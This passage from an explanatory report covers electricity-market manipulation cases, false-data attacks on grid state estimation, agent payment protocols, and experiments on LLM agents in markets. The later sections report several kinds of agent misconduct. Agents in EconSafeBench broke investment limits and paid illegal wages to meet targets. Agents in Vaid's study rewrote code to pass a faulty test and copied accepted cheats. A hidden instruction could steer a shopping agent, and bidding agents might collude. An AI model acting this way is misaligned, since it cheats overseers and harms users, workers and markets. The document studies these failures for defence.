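or $18 per megawatt-hour, which is well below the market price. The operator's software buys it a day ahead. The next day, the unit sets its real-time price slightly above the market's, so the software tells the plant to drop to its minimum. The unit buys back the cheap part of its offer, and the operator still owes $90 per megawatt-hour for the expensive part. Because of how California calculated the compensation, the unit also kept its market revenue for the same power.

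On 22 September 2010, one of the plants earned $71,962 in the market and cost $106,567 to run. A make-whole payment of $159,987 turned that loss into a profit of $125,382. By the end of March, the two plants had made $27 million before rent.

The unit also exploited the fact that a plant can't stop instantly. It offered cheap power until midnight and asked $999 per megawatt-hour for the two hours after that. The operator's software scheduled one day at a time, so it accepted the evening offer without taking the next day's price into account. The operator then had to pay $999 while the plant wound down, when the market price was about $12.

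### Is a misleading bid a lie?

FERC's enforcement staff considered these California bids fraudulent, even though the unit really was offering power at the prices it named and didn't misstate any fact about the plants. The staff said the bids "falsely appeared economic" to the software and were designed to lose money in the market and collect compensation. FERC argued that manipulation doesn't have to break a specific rule, since no list of rules could cover every scheme. The unit admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied the violations.

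One of the unit's bids in the Midwest did contain a false claim. The unit told MISO, the grid operator for much of the Midwest and the Gulf South, that a plant in Michigan had to run for at least 20 hours at a time, when the true minimum was four. The bid would have brought in about $2.5 million for $123,000 worth of gas, but a MISO operator overrode the software. FERC's *Order Granting Clarification* (2013) summarises a separate case, in which FERC suspended the unit's right to sell at market prices for six months because of statements that broke FERC's rules.

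An operator can check a minimum running time against a plant's design, but it can't check a price that way, because a bidder may choose any price within the limits. It can only change the rules so that a misleading price is no longer profitable.

California's operator did this in March 2011, six months after the scheme began. Its internal market monitor had asked the traders to explain their bids, and they hadn't mentioned the compensation. By then the unit was already trying other methods. FERC counted 12 strategies, and the unit started 10 of them while an investigation was under way. Operators had to request five rule changes in response.

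In July 2013, the unit agreed to return $125 million and pay a $285 million penalty. California's operator also recalculated past payments after finding a flaw in its formula. The operator expected to recover $52 million, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Grants CAISO's Request for Declaratory Order* (2013).

The unit used the operators' daily reports to learn how their software responded, and could soon predict most of the results. An LLM agent could run many more such experiments, so a coordinator that fixes one loophole at a time might never catch up.

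### Inflated baselines

Some grid operators pay customers to use less electricity when supply is short. The operator calculates the payment by subtracting the customer's actual use from a baseline, an estimate of what the customer would have used otherwise. The baseline usually comes from the customer's consumption on earlier days, so a customer can raise the payment by using more on those days.

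Suppose a factory normally takes 50 MW from the grid and can cut this to 40 MW for four hours. The grid operator pays $100 per megawatt-hour saved. On the days that set the baseline, the factory turns down its own generator and takes 55 MW from the grid instead.

| | Honest baseline | Inflated baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50 MW | 55 MW |
| Use during the shortage | 40 MW | 40 MW |
| Reduction paid for | 10 MW | 15 MW |
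| Payment for four hours | $4,000 | $6,000 |

The factory saves 10 MW but gets paid for 15. If it drew the extra 5 MW for four hours a day for five days, at $40 per megawatt-hour, the trick cost it at most $4,000. It recovers that in two shortages. Every meter reading in this example is accurate, and only the claim that 55 MW was normal is false.

FERC accused a consultancy, Competitive Energy Services, and Richard Silkman of inflating baselines in New England to claim larger reductions later. In its *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013), FERC found that the consultancy had manipulated the market and made no effort to correct this. On the same day, FERC issued another *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013) against the paper company Lincoln Paper and Tissue.

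The consultancy and Silkman fought the case in court. FERC's *Orders to Show Cause Proceedings* shows that it began in July 2012 and ended with a settlement in November 2020. The eight years of proceedings recovered $1,475,000, made up of $1,308,159 in penalties and $166,841 in repaid profits.

A customer could instead promise to stay below a fixed level, such as 40 MW, during a shortage. The operator can check that promise directly with a meter. But to decide how much the promise is worth, the operator still has to estimate how much power the customer would have used without it.

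### Customers who had never agreed

In a capacity market, the operator pays participants to be available in an emergency. Like plants on standby, they may collect the money for years without ever having to deliver.

Philip Mango set up a company called Ketchup Caddy to sell a car accessory. According to FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalties* (2024), he and a programmer friend later used it to sell demand cuts to MISO. The friend built a tool that copied customers' data from the website of Ameren, an Illinois utility. Mango then registered some of those customers as willing to cut their demand in an emergency, without ever contacting them.

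MISO required a financial guarantee of about $229,000 and rejected customers whom another company had already registered, but it didn't check with the customers themselves. Its rules also allowed a "mock test" in place of a real reduction, so the company sent graphs of weeks in which a customer's consumption had happened to drop for an hour or two.

The company sold 211.1 MW in the 2019 auction, 303.2 MW in 2020 and 372.3 MW in 2021. That form of mock test was an option only before the 2020–21 year, so whatever replaced it didn't stop the scheme from growing.

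Mango and his partner each received just over $500,000. Other suppliers lost more, because the fake capacity lowered the auction price. MISO's market monitor reran the auctions without it and found that the other suppliers would have earned another $17.6 million, about 17 times what the two men made together.

An anonymous tip to MISO's hotline exposed the scheme. FERC's staff began investigating in April 2021, according to S&P Global, and MISO removed the company from the market that October. Mango admitted under oath that the customers wouldn't have responded in an emergency. In December 2024, FERC ordered him to repay $506,502, and fined him $1.5 million and the company $25 million. His partner had already settled and returned his share.

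FERC also investigated whether the former chief executive of Voltus, which sells its customers' cuts in electricity demand, had registered customers without their consent. Voltus settled for $18 million, $7.1 million of which FERC classed as returned revenue, and the former chief executive paid another $1 million.

MISO has since tightened its rules. In November 2025, FERC approved stricter requirements for customers who want to skip a real test (Troutman Energy Report, *Market Policy*). In October 2026, it approved tougher penalties for failing to deliver. Two commissioners want people to watch whether the penalties also drive out customers who perform well (Howland, 2026, *FERC approves tougher MISO penalties for nonperforming demand-side resources*).

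### Who owns a refrigerator's energy savings?

The largest case is still in dispute. American Efficient bought sales data on efficient light bulbs and appliances from retailers such as Home Depot, estimated how much electricity the products would save, and sold those savings as capacity. FERC's chairman, Laura Swett, gives the example of a $10,619 refrigerator in *Chairman Swett's Concurrence*. American Efficient paid Home Depot 15 cents for the record of the sale and the right to claim the savings, without the customer's knowledge.

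The company made such claims for more than a billion products. It collected about $473 million from PJM and $15.5 million from MISO, according to National Law Review's *FERC Imposes $1.1 Billion Penalty for Alleged ‘Brazen’ Capacity Market Fraud* (2026). Swett (2026), in *Executive Summary*, adds that the company received $26.9 million in bonuses that should have gone to generators that outperformed during a storm.

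In April 2026, FERC ordered American Efficient and its affiliates to return about $410 million and pay a $722 million penalty. It gave three grounds:

- The company had no right to the savings, because that right belongs to the customer who installs the product.
- Its program wasn't designed to save electricity that people would otherwise have used. Some of the sales took place before the retailer had even signed a contract with the company.
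- It misled the operators, for example by not telling PJM that two other operators had excluded it.

American Efficient denies all wrongdoing. It says that small payments on every sale encourage retailers to promote efficient products, and that PJM knew how the program worked and never required proof that it caused extra savings. FERC quotes the company's former policy director, who testified that the company didn't believe it was causing energy efficiency.

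Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School is less certain about FERC's case. Inside Climate News' *Feds Fine Durham-Based Energy Efficiency Company $722 Million* reports his view that PJM's contract with the company didn't require a link to the retail customer, and that conduct can look bad and still be legal. To collect the penalty, FERC has to prove its case from the beginning in federal court.

It may not collect much even if it wins. Sorg (2026) reports in *North Carolina Energy Company Accused of Fraud Files for Bankruptcy* that American Efficient filed for bankruptcy in July 2026. Law360's *NC Energy Efficiency Aggregator Hits Ch. 11 After $1B Penalty* puts the company's estimated liabilities at between $1 billion and $10 billion.

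The New England operator partly disqualified an affiliate in August 2019, and MISO excluded the company completely in March 2021. The company didn't tell PJM, its biggest customer, about either decision. Coordinators of LLM agents could avoid this problem by telling one another whom they have excluded and why, as long as an excluded participant can't return under a new name.

### Requests to connect projects that may never exist

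Before a grid operator lets a new power plant connect, it studies which lines it would have to upgrade. For years, most US operators studied requests in order of arrival. A place in the queue was cheap, so a developer who wanted to build one wind farm could request connections at five sites and keep the cheapest. Each request the developer withdrew could force the operator to redo its studies for projects later in the queue.

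FERC's Order No. 2023, issued in July 2023, requires operators to study projects in groups and give priority to those that are ready. Developers have to show that they control the land, pay a study deposit of up to $250,000, and put down further deposits as the project advances. A developer whose late withdrawal harms other projects can owe a penalty of up to 20% of its share of the grid upgrade costs.

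A federal appeals court upheld FERC's revised grid connection policy at the end of July 2026. The court found that FERC had clearly acted within its authority to reduce the backlog, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs FERC's Revised Grid Hookup Policy*. Farah and Camacho (2026) report in *DC Circuit upholds FERC rule to speed up clean energy grid connections* that environmental groups welcomed the decision.

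Data centres have created a similar problem on the demand side. Suppose a company plans one 500 MW data centre and asks three utilities for a connection. Each request is sincere, since the company would build at whichever site is ready first. But if each utility adds 500 MW to its forecast, the region appears to need 1,500 MW. Other customers may then have to pay for lines and power plants that nobody uses.

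Texas passed Senate Bill 6 in June 2025 to discourage duplicate requests for grid connections. It requires regulators to make customers of 75 MW or more disclose any similar request in the state that could replace the one they are making. These customers must also pay at least $100,000 for an initial study.

In July 2025, Ohio's regulator required new data centres in AEP Ohio's territory to pay for at least 85% of the electricity they say they need, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. Requests there fell from about 30,000 MW to 13,000 MW. The cost may have put off some genuine projects too, so the drop doesn't prove that the other 17,000 MW was speculative.

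### False readings that agree with one another

Operators can't measure everything on the grid, so they estimate its condition from many meter readings, which is called state estimation. The readings should be consistent with each other, so the operator can detect a faulty meter when they aren't. In *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (2009), Liu, Ning and Reiter showed that coordinated false readings can pass this check.

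Suppose three identical lines connect places A, B and C. The flow on each line depends on the difference between the voltage angles at its ends, as in the dispatch equations. The flow from A to C must therefore equal the flow from A to B plus the flow from B to C.

| Readings | A to B | B to C | A to C | Do they fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 30 MW | 20 MW | 50 MW | Yes |
| One false | 40 MW | 20 MW | 50 MW | No |
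| Two false | 40 MW | 20 MW | 60 MW | Yes |

The two false readings describe a possible but incorrect state of the grid. If they make a line look full, they could also change local prices.

The general argument takes only a few lines of algebra. Let x be the unknown state of the grid, z the list of readings, and H the table of numbers that links them, so that z = Hx apart from small errors. The operator finds the estimate x̂ that fits best and raises an alarm if the mismatch, z − Hx̂, is too large. Suppose an attacker wants to shift the estimate by c and adds Hc to the readings. The new mismatch is

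(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is the same as before. If the true readings would have passed, the false ones pass too.

Adding meters doesn't help if the attacker controls them too. A second meter on the line from A to B would still show 30 MW and expose the lie, but if the attacker could also change that reading to 40 MW, the readings would be consistent again.

It helps to protect enough meters that their readings alone determine the grid's whole state. In the example, securing the meters on A to B and B to C is enough, because their readings determine what the third must show. Securing two meters on A to B is not enough, because an attacker could still change the readings from the other two lines together. In this simplified model, a grid with 300 connected places has 299 unknown angles, so it needs at least 299 protected readings that can't be calculated from one another.

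Liu, Ning and Reiter demonstrated their attack on simulated test grids and did not document anyone making money from it. The attack also requires detailed knowledge of the network. But the same reasoning applies to LLM agents that vouch for one another, so ten matching statements from agents under one owner's control are no better evidence than one.

### How long detection took

Operators checked some part of every claim before paying, but often not the part that was false.

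| Claim | Check before payment | First action | Penalty or settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| J.P. Morgan's California bids | Software compared the prices | After 6 months | After nearly 3 years |
| J.P. Morgan's 20-hour minimum | An operator overrode the software | Before payment | After nearly 3 years |
| Ketchup Caddy's demand cuts | MISO looked for duplicates and accepted graphs as tests | After nearly 2 years | After 5½ years |
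| American Efficient's savings in MISO | The company stated that it held the rights | After about 4 years | After about 9 years, disputed |
| American Efficient's savings in PJM | The company stated that it held the rights | After about 7 years | After about 12 years, disputed |

Detection was faster when the operator already had the evidence. California's operator could see the strange bids and the payments in its own records. In the Ketchup Caddy case, the customers had the evidence, and MISO paid for more than two years without asking them.

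Asking even a few of the registered customers would have been enough to expose the fakes. If one registered customer in ten is fake, a random sample of 30 has about a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of including at least one fake. If all of them are fake, one phone call is enough. Phone calls are much less useful against an inflated baseline, because only the people claiming the money know how much power the factory would have used.

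## How do LLM agents behave in markets with formal rules?

In experiments, LLM agents usually complete trades under formal rules, but whether they bid honestly, compare offers properly or respect legal limits varies greatly between models and settings. The protocols that now connect agents with different owners do little to change this, because they govern messages and payments and leave the choices to the agents.

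### The protocols behind a purchase

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, gives an agent a standard way to use other software, such as a calendar or a shop's catalogue. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) puts downloads of the MCP developer kits at more than 400 million a month. In the latest version, dated 28 July 2026, servers no longer keep a session open for each agent. According to the change log of the Model Context Protocol (2026), a server that needs to remember something between calls gives the agent a handle, which the agent sends back later. If a hotel's server holds a room for an agent, the handle works like a booking number.

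Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025, lets agents find one another and hand over tasks. Each agent publishes a card that describes what it can do and how to reach it. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* reports that more than 150 organisations have adopted the protocol and that version 1.0 is its first stable version. If two agents share no connection method, they don't connect, as an article from the Agentic AI Foundation explains. This default is fail-safe because the agents miss a trade rather than misunderstand a message.

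Neither protocol proves that a user agreed to a purchase. Google designed the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) for that purpose. AP2 relies on mandates, which are signed records of what a user has authorised. Version 0.2 added support for purchases that an agent makes while its user is away. Google has given AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards. The alliance announced the donation on 28 April 2026, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*.

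Suppose a user wants a certain pair of running shoes for at most $200, from either of two shops, and leaves an agent to buy them overnight. The steps below follow AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*. The agent could use MCP to search the catalogues and A2A to talk to the shops' agents.

| Step | What happens | New commitment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user approves the conditions on a trusted screen, which signs two "open" mandates, one for the goods and one for the payment | The user authorises any one purchase that meets the conditions |
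| 2 | The agent compares offers and fills a cart | None |
| 3 | A shop signs the cart, with a price of $180 | The shop agrees to sell on those terms |
| 4 | The agent signs two "closed" mandates for this cart | The user's general permission now covers this specific purchase |
| 5 | The user's payment provider checks the payment mandates and issues a token for this purchase | The shop can now request the money |
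| 6 | The shop checks the cart against the user's conditions, and its payment processor takes the payment | The money moves |
| 7 | The shop and the processor send signed receipts | None, but both sides now have a record |

In AP2, a user who is present approves the finished cart, so no open mandate is needed. If the user is absent and the shop isn't sure what they wanted, it can require them to come back and confirm. The signatures show what each party agreed to, but AP2 leaves disputes for others to handle.

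AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so they treat every LLM as a possible attacker. No LLM may control the trusted screen, and ordinary code must make all the checks. If a hidden instruction on a web page persuades the agent that the $199 pair is better than an identical pair at $120, the user can overpay by $79. But the agent can't spend $900 or buy from a third shop, because those purchases would fail the checks.

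If a message is lost at an intersection, a car can simply ask again, but a shopping agent that repeats a request because the receipt was lost might buy the same item twice. AP2 therefore forbids the agent to use the same open mandate for another purchase until it receives a signed rejection of the first.

This rule is weak because it binds the agent, which AP2 otherwise treats as a possible attacker. Payment providers and processors "may" reject overlapping mandates but don't have to. A hijacked agent could therefore sign for a pair of shoes at each shop and spend up to $400 unless a provider or processor rejected the overlapping mandates.

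AP2 has several rivals. Stripe, OpenAI and Meta created the Agentic Commerce Protocol, according to Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol*. Eco's *ACP Agentic Commerce Protocol Explained* reports that it launched with ChatGPT's Instant Checkout, which closed in March 2026 after about a dozen Shopify merchants had used it. Coinbase started x402, in which a server responds to a request with a price, and the agent pays and repeats the request. Stripe and the payments network Tempo created the Machine Payments Protocol, which Mao and colleagues judged the most mature of the protocols they reviewed in early 2026.

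AP2 was still in early pilots in late July 2026, according to Lumar's *AP2*, so most of the evidence on how agents behave in markets comes from experiments.

### Bargaining with and without rules

A2A carries an offer from one agent to another without checking whether the deal makes sense for either side. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) proposes stricter rules that fit inside A2A messages and tests whether they improve the results. The paper's sample code passes messages directly between the models, so the experiment tests the rules more than A2A itself.

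In the basic version of the task, two agents divide 100 units of good A and 100 units of good B. Agent 1 gets 2 points per unit of A and 1 point per unit of B, and agent 2's values are the reverse. If each takes all of the good it values more, they score 400 points together. If they split both goods evenly, which may look fairer, they score only 300, or 75% of the maximum.

The agents negotiated under three conditions:

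- In free conversation, they knew only that they should find a division both could accept.
- With formal messages, every offer had to state the shares and a turn number, and nobody could change the deadline.
- With formal messages and checks, a separate program also read each message before delivery. It returned any message that broke a firm rule. If an agent offered itself less than before, the program delivered the offer but flagged it as a possible mistake.

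Albayaydh and Zhao ran each condition 30 times with each of two Meta models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Scout. The efficiency figures cover only negotiations that ended in agreement, and the last column gives their standard deviation.

| Model | Condition | Agreements | Average efficiency | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Free conversation | 27 of 30 | 75.3% | 10.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Formal messages | 30 of 30 | 75.8% | 15.2 points |
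| Llama 3.1 8B | Formal messages and checks | 30 of 30 | 78.2% | 8.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Free conversation | 28 of 30 | 76.1% | 9.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Formal messages | 30 of 30 | 83.5% | 6.6 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Formal messages and checks | 30 of 30 | 82.8% | 5.8 points |

Every negotiation that used formal messages ended in agreement, but free conversation did almost as well. Albayaydh and Zhao read the three failed conversations from Llama 3.1 and found that two had ended in a deal their software hadn't recognised. In the third, an agent had written "ACCEPT" under its own counter-offer.

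The checks mainly made the results more consistent. Llama 3.1's results varied more with unchecked formal messages than in free conversation, so the checks may partly have fixed a problem that the formal messages caused. Llama 3.1's deals were also hardly better than an even split. Llama 4 Scout gained about 7 points from the formal messages and nothing further from the checks.

The checks can only catch violations of the rules, so a misleading argument in a correctly formatted message passes. Albayaydh and Zhao also didn't measure how much time or money the checks require.

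In a harder task, three agents had to agree on how to divide five jobs. They succeeded in only one of 24 attempts. A programming error had given the agents the same instructions in every condition, so the task couldn't have shown whether rules help.

### One truthful bidder and one nearly truthful bidder

Albayaydh and Zhao also ran a sealed-bid auction with three agents, who valued the item at 40, 65 and 90. The highest bidder won and paid the second-highest bid, which is the strategy-proof Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule for a single item. Each model played 30 auctions, with formal messages and checks.

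| Model | Highest-value agent won | Winner bid exactly 90 | Range of winning bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 75 to 100 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 90 |

Llama 3.1's winning bids were close to the true value on average, at 0.93 below it, but only one matched it exactly. Albayaydh and Zhao conclude that a mechanism's guarantee doesn't automatically carry over to the behaviour of LLM agents.

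The theorem behind the auction proves that a truthful bid does at least as well as any other, whatever the rivals do. We can use it to predict a bid only if we assume that the bidder wants the best result for itself and chooses its bid accordingly. An LLM produces a bid from its instructions and training, and may never compare how different bids would turn out. It may, for example, imitate bidders in ordinary auctions, who pay what they bid and so have good reason to bid low.

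Llama 3.1's errors also cost it nothing in this auction. If the rivals bid their true values, every bid above 65 wins the item at a price of 65, so bids of 75, 90 and 100 all earn a profit of 25. The errors would matter against other rivals:

- If a rival bid 80, a bid of 75 would lose an item worth 90 that the agent could have bought for 80, so it would miss a profit of 10.
- If a rival bid 95, a bid of 100 would win and pay 95 for an item worth 90, a loss of 5.

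The experiment therefore shows imprecise bidding rather than successful manipulation. Albayaydh and Zhao define a violation as a misreport that changes the outcome in the agent's favour, and a bid of 75 or 100 didn't do that here. The auction itself worked as the theorem predicts.

They warn that if a company replaced the model behind its agent, the agent's bidding could change with no visible sign until a rival's bid happened to expose the change. Anyone who looked only at who won would have seen no difference between the models.

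Under a strategy-proof rule, an owner can avoid some of this risk by having ordinary code bid the item's value. The LLM may still have to estimate that value, and no auction rule corrects a bad estimate.

This small test used one set of values and two models from one developer, both weak by the standards of late 2026. The models never bid against each other. Software errors also affected the first results. The program initially read the first number in each answer as the bid, which made Llama 4 Scout look less truthful than it was.

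### Choosing among many sellers

An agent that bids perfectly can still make a bad purchase if it chooses the wrong seller. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market that Microsoft built with a researcher from Arizona State University. Some agents buy on behalf of customers, and others sell on behalf of restaurants or building contractors. They can search, send messages, propose orders and pay.

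A typical customer wants one to three dishes and one or two features, such as parking. The purchase has to meet every requirement, or it is worth nothing:

customer's gain = value if all requirements are met − price paid

The researchers valued a suitable meal at twice the average price of the requested dishes. If the average is $10, the meal is worth $20, so an agent that buys one for $9 gains $11 for its customer. If it buys an $8 meal from a restaurant without the required parking, the customer loses $8. The larger version of the market had 100 customers and 300 businesses, and the researchers ran each experiment five times.

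When the search tool returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly reached the best possible total. When agents wrote their own search queries, which is more realistic, the leading commercial models still did better than a shopper who knew every price but not which restaurants had the required features.

When the researchers raised the number of search results from 3 to 100, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it may be capable of better results. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they found. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but didn't choose any better.

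One probable reason is that buyer agents tended to accept the first proposal they received. Bansal and colleagues report that this made a fast response 10 to 30 times as valuable to a seller as a better offer. The buyers' habit had much the same effect as a first-come, first-served rule, although the market had no such rule.

A coordinator could reduce this advantage by holding all proposals briefly, as Vasirani and Ossowski's intersection manager does with bids, and then delivering them together in random order. This would remove the reward for speed, though an agent might still favour whichever proposal it reads first.

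### Breaking limits to reach a target

The agents in Bansal and colleagues' market had no reason to break a rule to help their customers, but those in EconSafeBench, the benchmark from *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, do. Its 828 cases range from managing investments to running a sales platform. In some cases the user asks the agent to break a rule, in others a manager or client in the scenario pressures it to, and in the rest the agent only has a target to meet.

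All eight models broke rules. GLM-5 did so least often, in 8.5% of its actions, and Qwen2.5-7B most often, in 40.6%. When the models were given only a target, the rates of rule-breaking ranged from 10.1% to 29.5%.

The sharpest contrast came from a limit on how much of a fund an agent could put into one risky asset. None of the eight models exceeded the limit when the user told them to. When the user only set a target for returns, two models exceeded the limit in 92% and 94% of cases, and two others did so in more than 30%. A filter that looks for harmful requests would miss these cases because the user didn't ask the agent to break the limit.

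In a longer test, agents made decisions over 30 periods, and their targets became harder every ten periods. The table shows the share of actions that broke the rule, averaged across the eight models.

| Task | Periods 1–10 | Periods 11–20 | Periods 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managing investments | 0% | 87.5% | 84.0% |
| Setting wages | 0% | 0% | 43.8% |

In a comparison group whose targets stayed the same, no agent broke either rule. Agents began breaking the rules when the target became impossible to reach legally. In the wage task, the final target was 2,200 yuan, below the minimum wage of 2,320, and five of the eight models paid illegal wages. GPT-5.4 never did, but it broke the investment limit in every period after the tenth, so a model's compliance in one market was weak evidence that it would comply in another.

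A model that passes a test with easy targets may fail as soon as its owner sets a harder target. Violations rose so abruptly that a monitor relying on a gradual increase would usually have detected the change too late.

Formal rules can help here if software enforces them. The benchmark recorded the oversized trades to count them, but a trading system could reject them. US rules already require brokers to have controls that prevent excessive orders. Software could check compliance with a minimum wage just as easily.

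Privacy is much harder to enforce with a numerical limit. GLM-5 broke fixed limits in 2.7% of cases but misused private information in 41.7%. To prevent such misuse, a coordinator would need to know which information the agent used and whether the user had authorised its use for that purpose.

### How one accepted cheat spreads

Agents also respond to what other agents get away with. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent again for each round it played. Each agent received a programming problem with one wrong test, which no correct solution could pass. The instructions told agents not to work around the tests and to report a task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it wrote code to produce the wrong answer the test expected.

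Vaid found that 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier work, in which an automatic check labelled each piece "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheating accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Agents copied cheats less often when the cheats were no longer marked as accepted, but many still copied them. In one experiment, 96% of agents copied an accepted cheat, and 68% still did when the record added that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the cheat. In another, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated.

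Vaid's main explanation is that agents treated acceptance as permission. One sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests led 30 of 68 agents to cheat when working alone. But agents could also see in the record how to pass a test that no honest solution could pass, which may explain why they copied rejected work. Other participants can therefore still learn a method from work the coordinator refused, if they can see it.

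Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far cheating could spread from a single agent. Each agent could see the unlabelled work of six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. The share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. The spread also depended on the task, since none of the 3,055 agents cheated on another problem.

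Warnings worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. In smaller teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82% when the cheat was already recorded as accepted. Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests.

Most of these numbers come from one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. But Vaid cites another 2026 study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

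Vaid's agents were teammates writing code, so the results may not apply to competitors in a market. If they do, public records could let LLM agents learn from one another's successful false claims, even if the agents' owners never communicated. J.P. Morgan's traders learned from grid operators' daily reports in a similar way.

### Agents as drivers, airlines or power plants

None of these four studies put LLM agents in the role of a driver, an airline or a power plant. The older systems would make good tests because researchers already know how to cheat in them and what it gains. Three of the cases described earlier could serve with few changes:

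- **Traffic:** Two LLM drivers report when they want to cross, under the rule that favours the earlier time. Researchers could count how often they name a time they can't meet.
- **Airspace:** An LLM agent runs the airline that can gain ten minutes by hiding a cancelled flight. The test is whether it releases the slot.
- **Electricity:** An LLM agent bids for two unprofitable gas plants under California's rules from 2010. The test is whether it discovers that compensation pays better than selling power.

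A model may have read about the California case during training, and could then repeat the scheme from memory instead of discovering it. To test for discovery, researchers could change the compensation formula so that the original scheme fails and a different one works.

The electricity market would also be a good place to look for collusion. If two LLM agents bid on behalf of competing power plants day after day, both might learn that high offers raise the price for everyone. Bansal and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which pairs of agents colluded. A grid simulation could show how much collusion costs customers, because the dispatch equations give the price that honest offers would have produced.

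Even a good simulation leaves out the people behind the agents. In a real market, owners rewrite their agents' instructions when they lose money, and attackers look for new tricks when the old ones fail. The sellers in Bansal and colleagues' study faced no reviews or refunds, which could make a real seller more careful. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the experiments measure how cheating spreads better than how often it would start in a working market.

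## When is refusal a safe default for LLM agents?

Refusing an LLM agent's request is safe if waiting does little harm, the agent can't get around the refusal, and it hasn't left anything half done. A car can't enter an intersection without confirmation, and the equivalent rule for an agent that spends money is that it can't make a payment without confirmation.

*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) gives an example in which two agents share a $100,000 budget. Agent A proposes to spend $45,000 and agent B $60,000. Suppose A is buying a machine and B is buying computing time. Their company can afford either purchase but not both, which would total $105,000.

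### When each agent checks for itself

Agents A and B both look up the company's balance at 9:00 and see $100,000. A checks that it can afford $45,000, B checks that it can afford $60,000, and both pay. Each check was correct, but the company has overspent by $5,000. Database researchers call this write skew. *Global Coherence* (2026) proves that agents can't protect a shared budget if each checks only its own spending, however carefully.

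Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, reproduced the failure with three agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5. They shared a budget of 60 units, each worth a thousandth of a cent, and each agent made one model call costing 23 units. In all 30 trials, the three agents checked the budget before any had recorded its spending, so together they spent 69 units. When the agents had to reserve the money first, they never overspent. The trials were nearly identical, so they show how the failure works but not how common it is. Khan also collected 63 reports of real agents overrunning their budgets between 2023 and 2026.

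*Global Coherence* gives two remedies. A central ledger can check the total before each payment, or each agent can have a fixed quota, which is simpler but less flexible. If A and B get $50,000 each, B can't buy its computing time even if A never spends anything. *Concordat* (2026), which describes software for coordinating agents, uses a form of quota. An agent that hands work to another also hands over part of its own budget, so the two can't spend the same money. An early version let agents hand over negative amounts, which increased their own budgets.

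### Reserve, confirm, commit, release

With a central ledger, a coordinator holds the money and handles each purchase in four steps:

1. **Reserve.** The agent requests an amount. The coordinator checks the total and sets the money aside in a single operation, so no other request can slip in between.
2. **Confirm.** The coordinator sends a reservation number, the amount, the seller's name and an expiry time, such as ten minutes from now.
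3. **Commit.** The agent tells the coordinator to go ahead, and the coordinator pays the seller.
4. **Release.** The coordinator frees any money the purchase didn't need. It frees the whole amount if the agent cancels or the reservation expires.

| Event | Free | Reserved | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $100,000 | $0 | $0 |
| A reserves $45,000 | $55,000 | $45,000 | $0 |
| The coordinator refuses B's request for $60,000 | $55,000 | $45,000 | $0 |
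| A's reservation expires unused | $100,000 | $0 | $0 |
| B asks again and reserves $60,000 | $40,000 | $60,000 | $0 |
| B commits | $40,000 | $0 | $60,000 |

The coordinator has to refuse some requests that would have fit within the budget, because agents often don't know in advance exactly how much of it a call will use. In Khan's experiment, each agent reserved 31 units for a call that used 23. The budget of 60 could have covered two calls, but only one agent got a reservation. With equal quotas of 20 units, no agent could start. Khan's default method reserved an average of 6.2 times the amount actually used. A more precise method came close to the actual amount but added about 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call.

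### Lost messages and crashes

If the coordinator's confirmation to A is lost, A asks again. If the coordinator couldn't recognise the repeat, it would reserve a second $45,000 and leave only $10,000 for everyone else. Each request therefore needs its own number, so that the coordinator can resend the first confirmation. The same number prevents a double payment when A repeats a commit because the reply was lost. *Agent libOS* (2026) cites RIFL, a method that combines stable request numbers with a lasting record of completed requests.

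If A crashes before it commits, its reservation expires and B can use the money. If A crashes afterwards, the coordinator's records show the payment. A crash is harder to handle when A pays sellers directly, because it may have paid without reporting it. The coordinator should then count the $45,000 as spent until it has checked with the seller. If A never paid, B waits unnecessarily, but the company doesn't overspend.

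While the coordinator is down, no agent receives a confirmation, so none spends. But if it kept its reservations only in memory, after a restart it would lose A's $45,000 reservation and confirm B's for $60,000. It has to save each reservation before confirming it, and also record how far each purchase has got. *Cordon* (2026), a design for agents that use outside tools, keeps enough records to distinguish actions it completed, cancelled, left pending or tried to reverse.

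### When two coordinators have to agree

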